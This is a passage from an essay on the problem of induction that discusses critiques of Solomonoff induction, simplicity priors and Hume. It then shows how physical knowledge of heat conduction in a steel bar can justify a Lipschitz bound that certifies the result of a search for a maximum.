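Several objections in Sterkenburg's survey apply to this proposal, although the survey appeared six months earlier, in March 2026. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Given any predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and the predictor never learns to predict it. Nesterov's resisting oracle is similar in that it fixes each function value only after the algorithm has chosen the point to evaluate.

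Advocates of Solomonoff induction reply that it is an ideal that real methods should approximate. Sterkenburg considers this advice almost empty, because for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit under which the predictor counts as an approximation. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, but by this argument every predictor one could run does too. Every approximation also loses what made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable sequences.

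Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the ideal works. The proof requires only that every program receive positive weight, so it would still hold if some long programs had more weight than short ones. Sterkenburg concludes that it is more useful to work out which assumptions a given method makes and when they are appropriate.

The vantage point partly addresses this criticism by giving a reason to prefer some languages to others. The mixture is still uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyse limits on computing time.

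Applying their theorem to a search raises a further difficulty, because a predictor can score very well on everything the searcher observes while the search misses the maximum. Suppose g is the true function and the mixture assigns h a million times the probability of g. If the searcher evaluates 0.6, the mixture loses about 20 bits, which is little over a long series of predictions. If the searcher never evaluates there, the mixture loses nothing, but recommending 0.5 still has a simple regret of about 4.92. For the five points, this vantage point justifies preferring h to g, given what we know now. It does not provide a certificate, and because the weights are incomputable, we cannot state exactly how strong the preference should be.

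### Knowledge of the subject

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that one assumption underlies them all. The first claim does not imply the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald build on this point, arguing that a particular inquiry usually rests on specific assumptions about its subject. On this view, a searcher has to defend a particular value of L rather than the uniformity of nature.

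Physics sometimes provides such a value. Suppose the five outputs are temperatures in hundreds of degrees Celsius, measured along a steel bar one metre long that a small heater has warmed until the temperatures settled. The temperature's slope at any place equals the heat flow there divided by the bar's conductivity and its cross-sectional area. If the conductivity is 50 watts per metre per degree, the area is one square centimetre and the heat flow is never more than one watt, the slope is at most

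1 / (50 × 0.0001) = 200 degrees per metre.

In the example's units, this means L is 2. The engineer can then say that the hottest point is between 40 and 65 centimetres from the left end and is at most 15 degrees hotter than the middle, which is at 80 degrees. This is a claim about the bar itself, whereas the model-relative answer was only a conditional.

The claim still depends on assumptions, now about heat and steel. If the bar were made of an alloy that conducts heat half as well, L would be 4 and the certificate would grow from 15 degrees to 40. The engineer trusts the law of heat conduction because it has held in many experiments, and the conductivity figure because it was measured on similar steel. Hume would ask why results from other experiments and other pieces of steel should hold for this bar.

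Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that the circle has become a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Norton's view that the regress ends harmlessly, while Schurz and Paul Thorn think it still leads to scepticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that specific assumptions are enough to escape Hume's argument. They are surely right when the opponent doubts all induction at once, because each new assumption is open to the same doubt.

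Most searchers accept some induction, and replacing an assumption about L with one about physics helps them a good deal. Five temperature readings cannot rule out a Lipschitz constant of 100, but the evidence about conductivity comes from other sources, and the engineer can add to it by testing a sample cut from the bar. The physical assumption must also be consistent with everything else people have observed about steel, which makes it much harder to adjust to suit a favoured answer.

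The same difficulty can arise with conductivity, which may vary along the bar and cannot be determined everywhere from samples taken in a few places. A layer one millimetre thick that conducted heat a hundred times worse than the rest could produce a step of 20 degrees, more than the certificate allows. To rule out such a layer, the engineer would rely on knowledge of how mills make steel bars.

Scientists do not always have subject knowledge this good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Marc Lange, who argues from historical cases that scientists sometimes have to make inductive inferences with very little theory. Kanda's search for a cell-culture recipe seems closer to that situation. No known law limits how much the brown area of a dish can change between neighbouring recipes. A biologist can say that similar recipes have usually given similar cultures, which is the kind of reason Hume questioned.
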